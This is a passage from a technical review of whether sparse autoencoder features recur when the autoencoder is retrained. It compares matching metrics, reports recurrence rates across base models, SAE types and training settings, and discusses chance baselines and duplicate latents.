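Here n is the number of latents in each dictionary, and the sum runs over the pairs (i, j) in a one-to-one pairing. The example gives 1.85/3, or about 0.62. For dictionaries of different sizes, the general formula divides by the smaller size, as the repeatability rate does.

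PW-MCC has no threshold, so pairs at 0.69 and 0.71 contribute almost equally to the score. However, very different sets of matches can have the same average. The 0.62 in the example comes from two good matches and one very poor one, but three pairs at 0.62 each would give the same score with no match reaching 0.7. Reporting PW-MCC alongside the share above a threshold distinguishes the two cases.

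PW-MCC's use of the absolute value is also debatable. Song and colleagues treat two dictionaries as equivalent if B = APD, where the matrix P reorders the latents and the matrix D rescales them and may flip their signs. Flipping a sign is harmless if activations can be negative, because the activation can flip as well. But in most SAEs activations are never negative, so a latent that adds a direction and a latent that adds its opposite have opposite effects. PW-MCC still treats them as a perfect match. Gerasimov and colleagues keep the sign, as does *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, so both would count such a pair as a miss.

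### Agreement between encoder and decoder

All the rules so far ignore the encoder vector, which determines when a latent fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that an SAE latent can learn the right decoder direction but almost never fire because its score is rarely among the k highest.

Li built an extreme case by shuffling the encoder vectors of trained SAEs among their latents and leaving the decoder directions alone. Every latent then had a decoder similarity of 1 to its counterpart in the original SAE. But none of the 640 pairs tested contained two latents whose removal had nearly the same effect on the base model.

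Paulo and Belrose guard against this problem with a stricter rule. They run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder vectors. They count a pair as a shared feature only if it appears in both pairings and both similarities are at least 0.7. In the example, if the encoder run paired A3 with B3, then A3 and B2 would no longer count as a shared feature, and the rate would drop to 1/3.

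The stricter rule can give a much lower figure. For one set of SAEs trained on handwritten digits, Jedryszek and Crook report that 48.3% of latents have a nearest neighbour above 0.7, but only 1.7% pass the stricter rule. The rules differ both in how they pair latents and in whether they use the encoder, so the figures do not show which difference matters more.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, report the two requirements of the strict rule separately. They compared an SAE trained on 5 million activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Matching by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner for 66.6% of latents, but only 2.2% also had both similarities above 0.7. The average decoder similarity was 0.454, so most latents failed the rule because their similarities were too low.

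Agreement between the two pairings is weak evidence by itself. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' examples, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, both pairings selected the same two latents, but one latent responds to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code. In two of their three published examples, the paired latents also have the same index in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights, so some of the 66.6% may be due to shared initial weights.

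### Reappearance probability

A match rate for a whole dictionary does not show which features recur. If half of the latents match in each comparison, the same half might match every time, or every latent might match half the time. The difference matters to a researcher who wants to rely on one particular feature.

Gerasimov and colleagues tell them apart by training many SAEs and following each latent of one run, the anchor, through all the others. Their estimate for latent i is

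p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / N

where N is the number of other SAEs and Xᵢ is the number of them that contain a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to latent i. If the largest similarities in five other SAEs are 0.75, 0.72, 0.41, 0.80 and 0.66, the latent reappears in three of them and p̂ᵢ is 0.6.

In their main experiment they trained 96 SAEs, so N is 95. They call a feature stable if its estimate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. A stable feature therefore has to reappear in at least 91 of the other 95 SAEs, and an unstable one in no more than 4. The standard error is about 5 percentage points for a feature that reappears half the time, which is precise enough to distinguish stable and unstable features from those in the middle. A study with only two SAEs would give every feature an estimate of either 0 or 1.

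The estimate has the same weaknesses as the nearest-neighbour rule. Several latents of the anchor can match the same latent in another run, and the matching does not use the encoder. The estimate also covers only features that the anchor learned, although Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the count with five different anchors. Every run used the activations in the same order, so p̂ᵢ estimates the chance that a feature reappears when only the starting weights change. Changing the data or its order as well could lower that chance.

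### Matching by activations

Researchers can also compare when latents fire, since two latents can have the same direction but respond to different inputs.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, pair latents by their decoder directions and then calculate how strongly each pair's activations correlate over the same inputs. They call the average the mean coefficient correlation (MCC). It is easy to confuse with Song and colleagues' score, which compares directions rather than activations.

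The two measures can diverge even when the directions are almost perfect. Choi and colleagues generated artificial data from about 3,000 known directions and trained a ReLU SAE on it. The SAE's directions had an average similarity of 0.983 to the true ones, but its activations correlated with the true activations at only 0.833. When they kept the learned directions and calculated the best activations separately for each input, the correlation rose to 0.975, so most of the gap came from the encoder.

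Comparing activations requires enough text or images for each latent to fire many times, which is a problem for rare features. It also misses cases where two latents fire on the same inputs but add different directions. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* checks decoder similarity against activations, the overlap in when latents fire, and causal effects, and compares each score with its own chance level.

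### Matching by effect

Someone who removes a feature to change a model's behaviour mostly needs to know whether its counterpart in another SAE would do the same job. Li tests this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. The experiment subtracts one latent's contribution from the activations at one layer, runs the remaining layers and records the change in the output, δ. It then does the same with the latent's one-to-one partner from another seed, which gives a change δ′. The output error is

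Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

with both sums taken over a set of images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first. Li tested 2,560 pairs in each of three settings, and between 12% and 70% passed.

No pair passed unless both its encoder and decoder similarities exceeded 0.7. Even among the pairs that cleared this bar, many failed:

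| Setting | Pairs with both similarities above 0.7 | Pairs that also pass the output test |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 512 | 304 (59%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,338 | 1,057 (79%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 2,016 | 1,790 (89%) |

The usual threshold therefore worked as a first filter in these settings, but it let through many pairs that are not interchangeable. The SAEs with the lowest pass rate were unusually dense, with an average of 552 latents active at once, so the percentages may not hold for sparser SAEs or for language models.

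Li's analysis also shows why 0.7 is too lenient for this purpose. Before the later layers run, the difference between the two contributions depends on three numbers: the decoder similarity c, the cosine similarity ρ between the two latents' activations across the images, and the ratio r of the second latent's overall activation to the first's. Expanding the square gives

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

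If c is 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, about twice the limit of 0.25, even when the two latents fire on exactly the same inputs (ρ = 1) and r takes its best value, 0.7. To meet the limit, cρ must be at least 0.866, so the decoder directions can be at most 30 degrees apart.

The test depends on which latent comes first, as the nearest-neighbour rule does. Suppose the partner's effect points the same way as the first latent's but is half as large. The error is 0.25 when measured from the first latent, so the pair just passes, but it is 1 when measured from the partner, so the pair fails.

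Running the later layers for every latent takes a lot of compute, so Li also tried using the layer error to predict the result. With the same limit of 0.25, the layer error gave the wrong answer for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule based on the encoder and decoder similarities alone, with thresholds fitted in a separate setting, was wrong for 57 to 86. The layer error can still miss differences that emerge later in the network. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451, and the disagreement persisted on a new set of images.

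## How many features recur when the autoencoder is retrained

Retraining an SAE from a new seed usually recovers between 30% and 80% of its features. The rate depends on the base model, the training recipe and the rule for matching features, so published figures are rarely directly comparable.

### The main measurements

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The training data was the output of the model's sixth feedforward block, which processes each token separately, across 8 billion tokens of text. Under the strict rule, which counts a feature as shared only if the encoder and decoder pairings agree, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features.

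Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs and took each of the nine in turn as the reference. On average, about 35% of the reference SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 58% chance of going unmatched in each comparison, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would go unmatched in all eight, so largely the same latents go unmatched each time. The unmatched share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that keeps falling towards zero. This suggests that some latents would stay unmatched however many SAEs they trained.

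Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. On average, a feature had about a 0.75 probability of reappearing in another SAE. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs) and 10% were unstable (at most 5%). For the overall average to be 0.75, the remaining 38% must have an average probability of roughly 0.6.

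By this count, two of the 96 SAEs would share about 75% of their features, far more than the 42% on Pythia. But Gerasimov and colleagues match features without using the encoder, which makes matches easier to find. Their dictionaries are also half the size, and they used a different base model.

Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs (0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B). PW-MCC is the average similarity of the paired directions, so this does not mean that 80% of features recur. In one comparison on Pythia, 83% of pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so at most 83% were above the usual threshold of 0.7. About 8% were below 0.34. Song and colleagues also tried several settings for each type of SAE and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC, so their figure is closer to the best that tuning can achieve than to the result for a typical SAE.

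The 30% is the rate of agreement between two SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on Llama 3.1 8B, the largest base model they tested. It does not measure whether features found in Pythia also exist in Llama.

It also doesn't show that larger models have less repeatable features, since the Llama dictionaries had 131,072 latents, four times as many as the Pythia ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found the opposite pattern. With 16,384 latents, 56% to 68% of features were stable on Gemma-2-2B, depending on the layer, compared with 34% to 48% on the much smaller GPT-2. That comparison doesn't isolate model size either, since 16,384 is about 7 times the length of Gemma's activation vectors and 21 times the length of GPT-2's.

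### Active latents and dictionary size

Features become less repeatable when more latents can fire at once. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, raising k, the number of active latents, from 32 to 80 lowered the share of stable features from 62% to 50% and raised the share of unstable ones from 5% to 12%. Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend on Pythia. One likely reason is that extra active latents give an SAE more ways to divide the same activation vector, so different runs divide it differently. However, a smaller k also lowers explained variance, which was 90.2% at k = 80 and 86.2% at k = 32.

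Setting k too low can also hurt. Song and colleagues made artificial data in which every vector combined exactly 8 true directions, then trained SAEs with k between 2 and 16. The SAEs recovered the true directions best at k = 8, and recovery fell more sharply below 8 than above it. An SAE with too few active latents has to merge features or leave some out. On real activations, Song and colleagues tried six values of k from 20 to 640. PW-MCC was highest at 20 for Pythia-160M and at 80 for Gemma-2-2B, so k has to be tuned separately for each base model and dictionary.

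The evidence on dictionary size is less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a set of experiments on GPT-2 small, points the same way. On a collection of web pages called OpenWebText, two seeds shared 83% of features with 3,072 latents, 66% with 6,144 and 55% with 12,288. Gerasimov and colleagues, however, found that the effect depends on the base model and the layer:

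| Base model and layer | 16,384 latents: stable / unstable | 32,768 latents: stable / unstable | 65,536 latents: stable / unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 33.9% / 21.9% | 35.6% / 16.1% | 38.7% / 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48.4% / 3.1% | 47.0% / 3.5% | 43.3% / 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51.3% / 6.2% | 56.9% / 9.6% | 31.6% / 46.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 68.1% / 0.5% | 62.9% / 0.8% | 50.9% / 2.0% |

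In layer 4 of GPT-2, features were more repeatable with a larger dictionary. On Pythia, the share of stable features rose and then fell sharply, and nearly half of the features in the largest dictionary were unstable. The matching rule may explain some of the disagreement with Paulo and Belrose, because a larger dictionary has more candidates for a nearest neighbour, but the extra candidates help less under their strict rule.

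Most of a small dictionary's features can also recur, at least as near matches, when a larger dictionary is trained. In *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, 89% of the features in a dictionary of 3,072 had a match in a dictionary of 12,288. Only 26% of the larger dictionary's features had a match in the smaller one, but this mostly reflects the difference in size, because 3,072 features can provide separate partners for only 25% of 12,288.

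### Training length, layer and data

Longer training makes more features recur, but with diminishing returns. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their main experiment with training runs of between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The unstable share dropped early, reaching 10% at 1 billion tokens, the length of their main runs, and then levelled off near 8%. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. Song and colleagues also saw PW-MCC rise during training for all seven types of SAE they tested, and one type was still improving when they stopped at 500 million tokens. A study with short training runs will therefore understate recurrence, but undertraining can't explain all of the instability.

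Deeper layers of GPT-2 gave more repeatable features. In the table above, with 16,384 latents, 22% of features are unstable in layer 4 and 3% in layer 10. Paulo and Belrose found a flatter pattern on Pythia, with nearly constant overlap in the middle layers and less in the early layers and the last one. Small differences between such figures mean little. For layer 7 of GPT-2 with 16,384 latents, Gerasimov and colleagues report 52% stable and 10% unstable features in their main experiment, but 45% and 8% in their comparison of layers.

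Changing the training text matters more than changing the seed. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compared SAEs trained on four collections of text: OpenWebText, two broad mixtures called the Pile and RedPajama, and TinyStories, which consists of simple children's stories. Depending on the dictionary size and the text, SAEs with different seeds shared between 55% and 83% of features. SAEs trained on different collections shared much less:

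| Training texts compared | Features matched |
|---|---|
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15% |
| The Pile and TinyStories | 11% |
| RedPajama and TinyStories | 6% |

TinyStories matches poorly, as expected, since an SAE can't learn a feature for legal citations from children's stories. The 29% for two broad mixtures is more worrying. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from single comparisons that use a nearest-neighbour rule, but the effects of text and seed differ greatly.

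The rates from Paulo and Belrose and from Gerasimov and colleagues therefore come from the easiest version of the test, in which only the seed changes. A feature that passes could still be specific to the training text. One proposed remedy is to train the SAE on text that the base model has written. *FaithfulSAE*, a 2025 paper by Cho and colleagues, which Gerasimov and colleagues cite, reports that this improves agreement between seeds.

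### TopK against L1

Researchers disagree about which type of SAE is more repeatable. Paulo and Belrose compared several types on GPT-2 and found that L1 SAEs overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even with similar numbers of active latents. They also cite two earlier GPT-2 studies, both using ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries, in which more than 90% of latents recurred. They suggest that TopK SAEs overlap less because TopK has an abrupt cut-off. A tiny change in the weights can move a latent into or out of the k highest, which may give training more places to get stuck.

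Gerasimov and colleagues' results on GPT-2 agree. Their comparison also includes JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent learns its own threshold for firing:

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
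| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

When both SAEs have about 60 active latents, the L1 SAE has a much larger share of stable features than the TopK SAE but a worse reconstruction. The gap in stability is smaller when the reconstructions are about equally good. To explain about 86% of the variance, the L1 SAE needs 91 active latents and the TopK SAE needs 32. At that level, the L1 SAE's share of stable features is 14 percentage points higher.

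Song and colleagues found the reverse on two other base models. These are their PW-MCC scores for five of the seven types:

| SAE type | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

A Gated SAE calculates whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested parts of its dictionary to reconstruct the activation vector without the rest of the dictionary.

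The three studies score recurrence differently, but this can't explain the reversal by itself. In Gerasimov and colleagues' sparser L1 SAEs, 81% of features have a match of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of the other runs. These features alone contribute at least 0.81 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.54, to the average nearest-neighbour similarity, which is above Song and colleagues' 0.47. PW-MCC could be lower than this average if the L1 SAEs contained many near-duplicates, because it pairs each latent with only one other. But Paulo and Belrose also pair latents one to one, and they still found higher recurrence with L1.

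Rare and dead latents probably explain more. PW-MCC counts every latent in the dictionary, including those that never fire, and rare latents match poorly. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Pythia, the rarest group of live latents had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent group. Their L1 SAEs had many more latents that rarely or never fired, which lowered the score.

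The L1 penalty itself doesn't seem to be the problem. Song and colleagues also trained the Gated SAEs with an L1 penalty, but these had few dead latents and scored 0.74 on Pythia. JumpReLU SAEs had many dead latents on Pythia and scored almost as badly as L1 SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues, by contrast, added a loss term that revives dead latents. Few latents in their L1 SAEs can have stayed near their random starting directions, because such latents would have counted as unstable, and only 0.3% did.

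Dead latents may not explain the whole gap, however. Suppose the live latents in Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs on Pythia matched as well as the average TopK latent, and the dead ones added nothing to the score. About 42% of the dictionary would then have to be dead to lower the score from 0.82 to 0.47. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found about 20% dead latents in ordinary ReLU SAEs, though they used a smaller dictionary and a shorter training run.

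The choice of settings also matters. Song and colleagues picked the most consistent setting for each type of autoencoder, without requiring equal reconstruction or equal numbers of active latents. On Pythia, they chose the smallest k they tried, where Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest TopK does best. They also chose the strongest L1 penalty they tried, so a stronger one might have scored higher. On Gemma, however, the best penalty was in the middle of the range, and L1 still scored 0.22 lower than TopK.

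Tests on artificial data conflict on which type of SAE does better. Song and colleagues generated data from 16 true directions, and TopK SAEs recovered them with an average similarity of 0.97, against 0.63 for L1 SAEs. The true activations in this test could be negative, which a ReLU SAE can't reproduce. Choi and colleagues used only positive activations and many more directions, and ReLU SAEs did better. They scored 0.97 against 0.81 for TopK SAEs with 6,144 true directions, and 0.78 against 0.23 with 9,216.

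Song and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions that include perfect reconstruction, TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary each time they are trained. They focused on TopK because its fixed number of active latents makes the proof easier, so the theorem is not evidence that L1 SAEs learn less consistent dictionaries.

Dead latents and the choice of settings therefore explain part of the conflict, but these results don't show how much. Both studies that favour L1 made the comparison on GPT-2, which Song and colleagues did not test. None of the three studies scored both types by both measures on the same base model, with equal reconstruction and equally few dead latents. Until a study does, the findings that TopK is unstable and that it is the most consistent apply only to the training recipes tested.

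### Penalising large weights

Several methods aim to make SAEs more repeatable by changing how they train. The simplest is weight regularization, which adds a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights to the training loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(‖E‖² + ‖D‖²)

Here ‖E‖² and ‖D‖² are the sums of the squared entries of the encoder and decoder matrices, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In their language-model experiments, Jedryszek and Crook kept every decoder direction at length 1, which made ‖D‖² constant, so the penalty affected only the encoder. A latent shrinks to zero if it contributes too little to the reconstruction to offset the penalty.

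On Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that recurred under the strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%, but about 90% of the dictionary was lost in the process. The starting share was also unusually low, since Paulo and Belrose got 42% under the same rule on a larger model of the same family, without any penalty. The average nearest-neighbour similarity among live latents rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7.

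Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features. They did not test this, but it is plausible because features in small dictionaries recur at a high rate on GPT-2 small.

They also tested whether adding a latent's direction to the activations steers the base model's text towards the latent's supposed concept. The success rate was 6.3% for the ordinary SAE and 13.0% for the regularized SAE, but this counts only latents for which another language model produced a valid explanation. All 300 latents sampled from the ordinary SAE had one, compared with 185 of 300 from the regularized SAE. If the other 115 counted as failures, the regularized SAE's rate would be 8%.

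### Tying the encoder to the decoder

In an ordinary SAE, a latent's encoder vector and decoder direction can diverge during training. Brzozowski and Chung found that the inner product of the two ends up near 1 for many latents and near 0 for another large group. They consider the latents near 0 to be artefacts of training. Their method, aligned training, forces the inner product to be exactly 1 for every latent, so adding one unit of a latent's direction to the activation vector raises that latent's score by exactly one.

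To enforce this, the SAE learns a free vector a for each latent and calculates the encoder vector v from a and the decoder direction u:

v = a + ((1 − u·a) / ‖u‖²) u

If u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a = (1, 0, 0), then u·a is 0.6 and the formula adds 0.4 times u to a. This gives v = (1.24, 0.32, 0), and u·v is 1, as required. The encoder vector can still have a component perpendicular to the decoder direction, so the constraint is looser than making the two identical. Brzozowski and Chung found that making them identical reduced dead latents but harmed reconstruction.

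On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and k = 20, aligned SAEs learned more similar directions across seeds than ordinary TopK SAEs did. The gap opened early in training and then widened. Brzozowski and Chung plot the gap but don't state its size. They argue that the constraint causes it, but attribute the reported stability of archetypal SAEs to shared starting points.

Aligned training adds no settings to tune and almost no computation. It improved reconstruction in most tests and nearly eliminated dead latents. On Gemma, however, ordinary SAEs with few active latents were slightly better at isolating an unwanted correlation so that researchers could remove it. The main runs used only 50 million tokens, when ordinary SAEs are still becoming more repeatable, so the advantage of aligned training may be different after longer runs.

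### Putting the latents in order

Another approach gives the latents a fixed order and requires the first few, and each larger group that includes them, to reconstruct the activation vector as well as possible. Wang, Quach and colleagues proposed this in *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), and Gerasimov and colleagues cite it as improving agreement between seeds.

A fixed order can raise a matched score by ruling out some dictionaries, but not merely by removing the arbitrary numbering of latents, which matching already ignores. Suppose the activation vectors form a flat, elongated cloud and an SAE has two latents that can take any value, positive or negative. Any two non-parallel directions in the plane of the cloud reconstruct it perfectly, so two runs may pick different pairs. If the first latent also has to reconstruct the cloud as well as possible on its own,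 it must point along the cloud's longest axis, and every run will find the same direction.

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity, so its few strongest latents must give a good reconstruction on their own. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, it raised the share of stable features from 52% to 72% and cut the share of unstable ones from 10% to 3%, while explained variance fell from 89.2% to 87.6%.

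Matryoshka SAEs are closer to Wang and colleagues' method, since they order the dictionary itself, but their features were less repeatable than those of plain BatchTopK SAEs. Song and colleagues' version combines nested groups with BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of inputs. It scored 0.63 on Pythia, compared with 0.77 for plain BatchTopK. Choi and colleagues found a similar drop on CLIP, a network that links images and text, where the average similarity of paired directions was 0.27 for Matryoshka and 0.48 for BatchTopK.

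### Replacing the encoder with a search

An encoder has to estimate all the activations in a single step, and its estimates are often poor. If the SAE adjusts its directions on the basis of poor estimates, different runs may drift towards different dictionaries. Choi and colleagues therefore remove the encoder. Their method, ConSDL, searches for the best activations separately for each vector x by minimising

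½‖x − Dz − d‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over all lists z with no negative entries. In their timing tests, the search took 30 steps. Another 5 steps then readjusted the chosen activations without the L1 penalty, to undo the shrinkage that the penalty causes. Only after this does ConSDL update the directions. An extra loss term pushes apart directions that are very similar and fire on the same input.

Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL on two language models and two image models, with three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity. The average similarity of paired directions was 0.84, which is 17.6% higher than the average for six other types of SAE. The average correlation between paired latents' activations was 0.78, which is 35.9% higher than the average for those six. Compared with the best alternative on each measure, the gains were only 1.9% for directions and 13.3% for activations, so the improvement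 is much clearer in when the latents fire than in which directions they add.

The gain was larger in some settings. With 12,288 latents on CLIP, about 9,000 directions had an average similarity above 0.7 to their partners in the other runs, compared with about 4,000 for a ReLU SAE. Reconstruction quality was similar to that of the other SAEs.

ConSDL's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. With 12,288 latents on Pythia-160M, it took about 10 times as long per token to train as a TopK SAE, and the finished dictionary took about 22 times as long to run. All four base models have activation vectors of only 768 entries, so it is unclear whether the method is practical for large models. The strict rule also can't be applied to ConSDL, because it has no encoder vectors to compare.

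### Pooling features from several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues raise the recurrence rate without changing the training objective. They pool the directions from several SAEs, remove near-duplicates and estimate how often each remaining direction reappears. They then initialize a new SAE with the 16,384 most repeatable directions and train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens. The new SAE has far fewer unstable features than an ordinary one and almost the same explained variance. On four standard tests of usefulness, it does slightly better on two and slightly worse on two.

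The method requires training several SAEs to produce one, though a modest number is enough. It also selects directions because they have already recurred. The brief training at the end made some of these directions less repeatable, which suggests that an SAE reconstructs activations better by using some directions that differ from run to run.

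## Agreement from chance, duplicates and shared starting points

Lenc and Vedaldi showed that even points placed at random can score well on a repeatability test, so a detector's score means little unless it is compared with the score for random points. SAE recurrence rates need a similar baseline. Two dictionaries can match by chance, because both contain many copies of the same direction, or because both training runs started from the same directions and stayed close to them.

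### The chance level

Suppose a dictionary consists of F random directions in a space of d dimensions, and we look for the one closest to some fixed direction. When d is large, the cosine similarity of two random directions roughly follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. In GPT-2 small, where d is 768, the standard deviation is 0.036. The chance that a random direction exceeds a similarity of t falls off roughly as exp(−dt²/2), so the expected number of directions above t is about

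F × exp(−dt²/2)

The best match lies near the value of t at which this number equals 1. Taking logarithms gives dt²/2 = ln F, and therefore

t ≈ √(2 ln F / d)

With 16,384 latents, ln F is about 9.70, and the formula gives √(19.4/768), or about 0.16. This is slightly too high, because exp(−dt²/2) overstates the tail of the bell curve. A more exact calculation gives about 0.14.

The chance level rises very slowly as the dictionary grows. A dictionary of 16 million latents would raise the estimate only to 0.21. The chance level falls when the activation vectors have more dimensions, to about 0.09 for 16,384 latents on Gemma-2-2B.

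A match at the usual threshold of 0.7 is almost impossible by chance. In GPT-2 small, 0.7 is 19 standard deviations above the average, and the probability that any of 16,384 random directions reaches it is less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Matches between random directions can't explain any noticeable part of the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia or the 75% that Gerasimov and colleagues found on GPT-2.

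Chance matters more for scores that average similarities, such as PW-MCC. Two random dictionaries of this size would score about 0.15. Two latents can also be more similar than chance without representing the same feature. In one pair from Paulo and Belrose, one latent responds to definite articles and other words common in legal language, and the other to punctuation and short connecting words. Their similarity is 0.27, and a random direction would almost never have a match that close.

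The formula assumes that directions are spread evenly over all d dimensions. If the directions in two dictionaries are concentrated in the same small part of the space, accidental matches become much more common. In a 20-dimensional space, a random direction would nearly always have a match above 0.7 among 16,384 others.

### Reconstruction improves before agreement does

An SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well with directions it never learned. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies SAEs to vectors that summarise places on Earth, and includes a baseline whose 1,024 directions stay random. The baseline picks 16 of these directions for each vector. On one set of vectors it explained 78% of the variance, compared with 70% for the first 16 principal components, which are the fixed directions that capture the most variance. Learning the directions does help,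 since on another set the random directions left 47% of the variance unexplained and a trained SAE left 8.4%. But two random baselines with different seeds would agree only at the chance level, even though both give passable reconstructions.

Liu (2026), in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found a related gap during ordinary training. The base model was a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when the average nearest-neighbour similarity between seeds was still no better than chance. The chance level is high here, at about 0.30, because the model's activation vectors have only 128 entries. Similarity then rose for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73.

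If training had stopped when the reconstruction looked finished, the two SAEs would have appeared to have nothing in common. Liu's Pythia-410M results also show how stopping early can mislead. With enough training, dictionaries across the whole range of sizes reached agreement of 4.3 to 4.7 times the chance level. With less training, there seemed to be a cut-off in agreement that depended on the dictionary's size relative to the effective number of dimensions in the activations.

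Multiples of the chance level are hard to compare between base models. In the arithmetic transformer, the final similarity of 0.73 is 2.44 times the chance level, and perfect agreement would be only about 3.3 times. Pythia-410M has activation vectors with 1,024 entries, for which the chance level is roughly 0.12 with a few thousand latents. A multiple of 4.7 there would correspond to a similarity below 0.6, lower than the arithmetic transformer's 0.73. Reporting the similarity and its chance level separately avoids this confusion.

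*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the same delay. When compute was limited, reconstruction could look finished while decoder similarity was within 1.5% of the chance level. A chance level for nearest neighbours does not apply to one-to-one pairs or to overlap in firing, so each type of score needs its own chance level. The study also treats comparisons between pairs of runs as dependent, because each run appears in more than one pair. With three runs, one unusual run distorts two of the three scores.

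Agreement can also appear early in training and then fade. Liu tried resampling, which gives dead latents new weights during training. The similarity between seeds jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level of SAEs trained without resampling. Resampling may have pointed the dead latents in both runs at the same badly reconstructed inputs. The two dictionaries would then have agreed because of the resampling rule, until further training moved the latents elsewhere.

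### A rotated dictionary

Real dictionaries have clusters of similar directions, so a null made of evenly spread directions may underestimate how often latents match by chance. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used a null that keeps the clusters. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M from three seeds. With 64 latents active at a time, about 64% of latents had a match of at least 0.7 in both of the other runs. Latents with close neighbours in their own dictionary recurred more often than isolated ones.

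This pattern might only mean that a latent in a crowded region has more nearby candidates to match by chance. To check, Lim and colleagues applied one random rotation to the whole partner dictionary. This preserves all angles within the dictionary, so it keeps the clusters intact but moves them to unrelated parts of the space. After the rotation, no latent had a match of 0.7 or higher.

They then labelled the latents closest to the rotated dictionary "stable", in the same proportion as before, to test whether crowding still predicted the label. Given one stable and one unstable latent, crowding ranked the stable one higher 50.1% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 81.6% for the real partner dictionaries.

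The rotation is an imperfect null because it breaks up matching features but also moves the partner dictionary out of the region of the space where both dictionaries are concentrated. Two dictionaries concentrated in the same region could therefore match by accident before the rotation but not after it. Lim and colleagues' comparison of activations is some evidence against accidental matching. The activations of stable latents and their best matches had a median correlation of 0.90, while the median for second-best matches was at most 0.03. An accidental neighbour would be unlikely to fire on the same tokens. The correlation was also highest in the most crowded regions, where accidental matches should be most likely.

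A null can also show whether a low rate results from too strict a threshold. In SAEs with 256 active latents, only 3.4% of features were stable at a threshold of 0.7. Lim and colleagues replaced this with a threshold based on similarities to random other features, which was lower for these SAEs. The share of features with matches rose to 12.6% to 15%, still far below the 66% to 84% for SAEs with fewer active latents, so the threshold accounts for only a small part of the difference.

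### Duplicate latents

An SAE can contain duplicate latents, much as DET2, the imaginary detector, reports every point twice. If we replace a latent with two copies that each fire at half the original strength, the reconstruction and the L1 penalty stay the same, because the two halves add up to the original activation. The loss of an L1 SAE therefore doesn't discourage duplicates. In a TopK SAE, the two copies would take up two of the k places, leaving less room for other latents and making the reconstruction worse.

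If every latent has a copy in both runs, the recurrence rate stays the same, as it did for DET2. The rate rises if only the recurring latents have copies. For example, if 50 of a dictionary's 100 latents recur and each of those 50 gains a copy, the rate rises from 50% to 67% (100 of 150), although neither run has found a new feature. One-to-one pairing doesn't prevent this, because each copy in one run can pair with a copy in the other.

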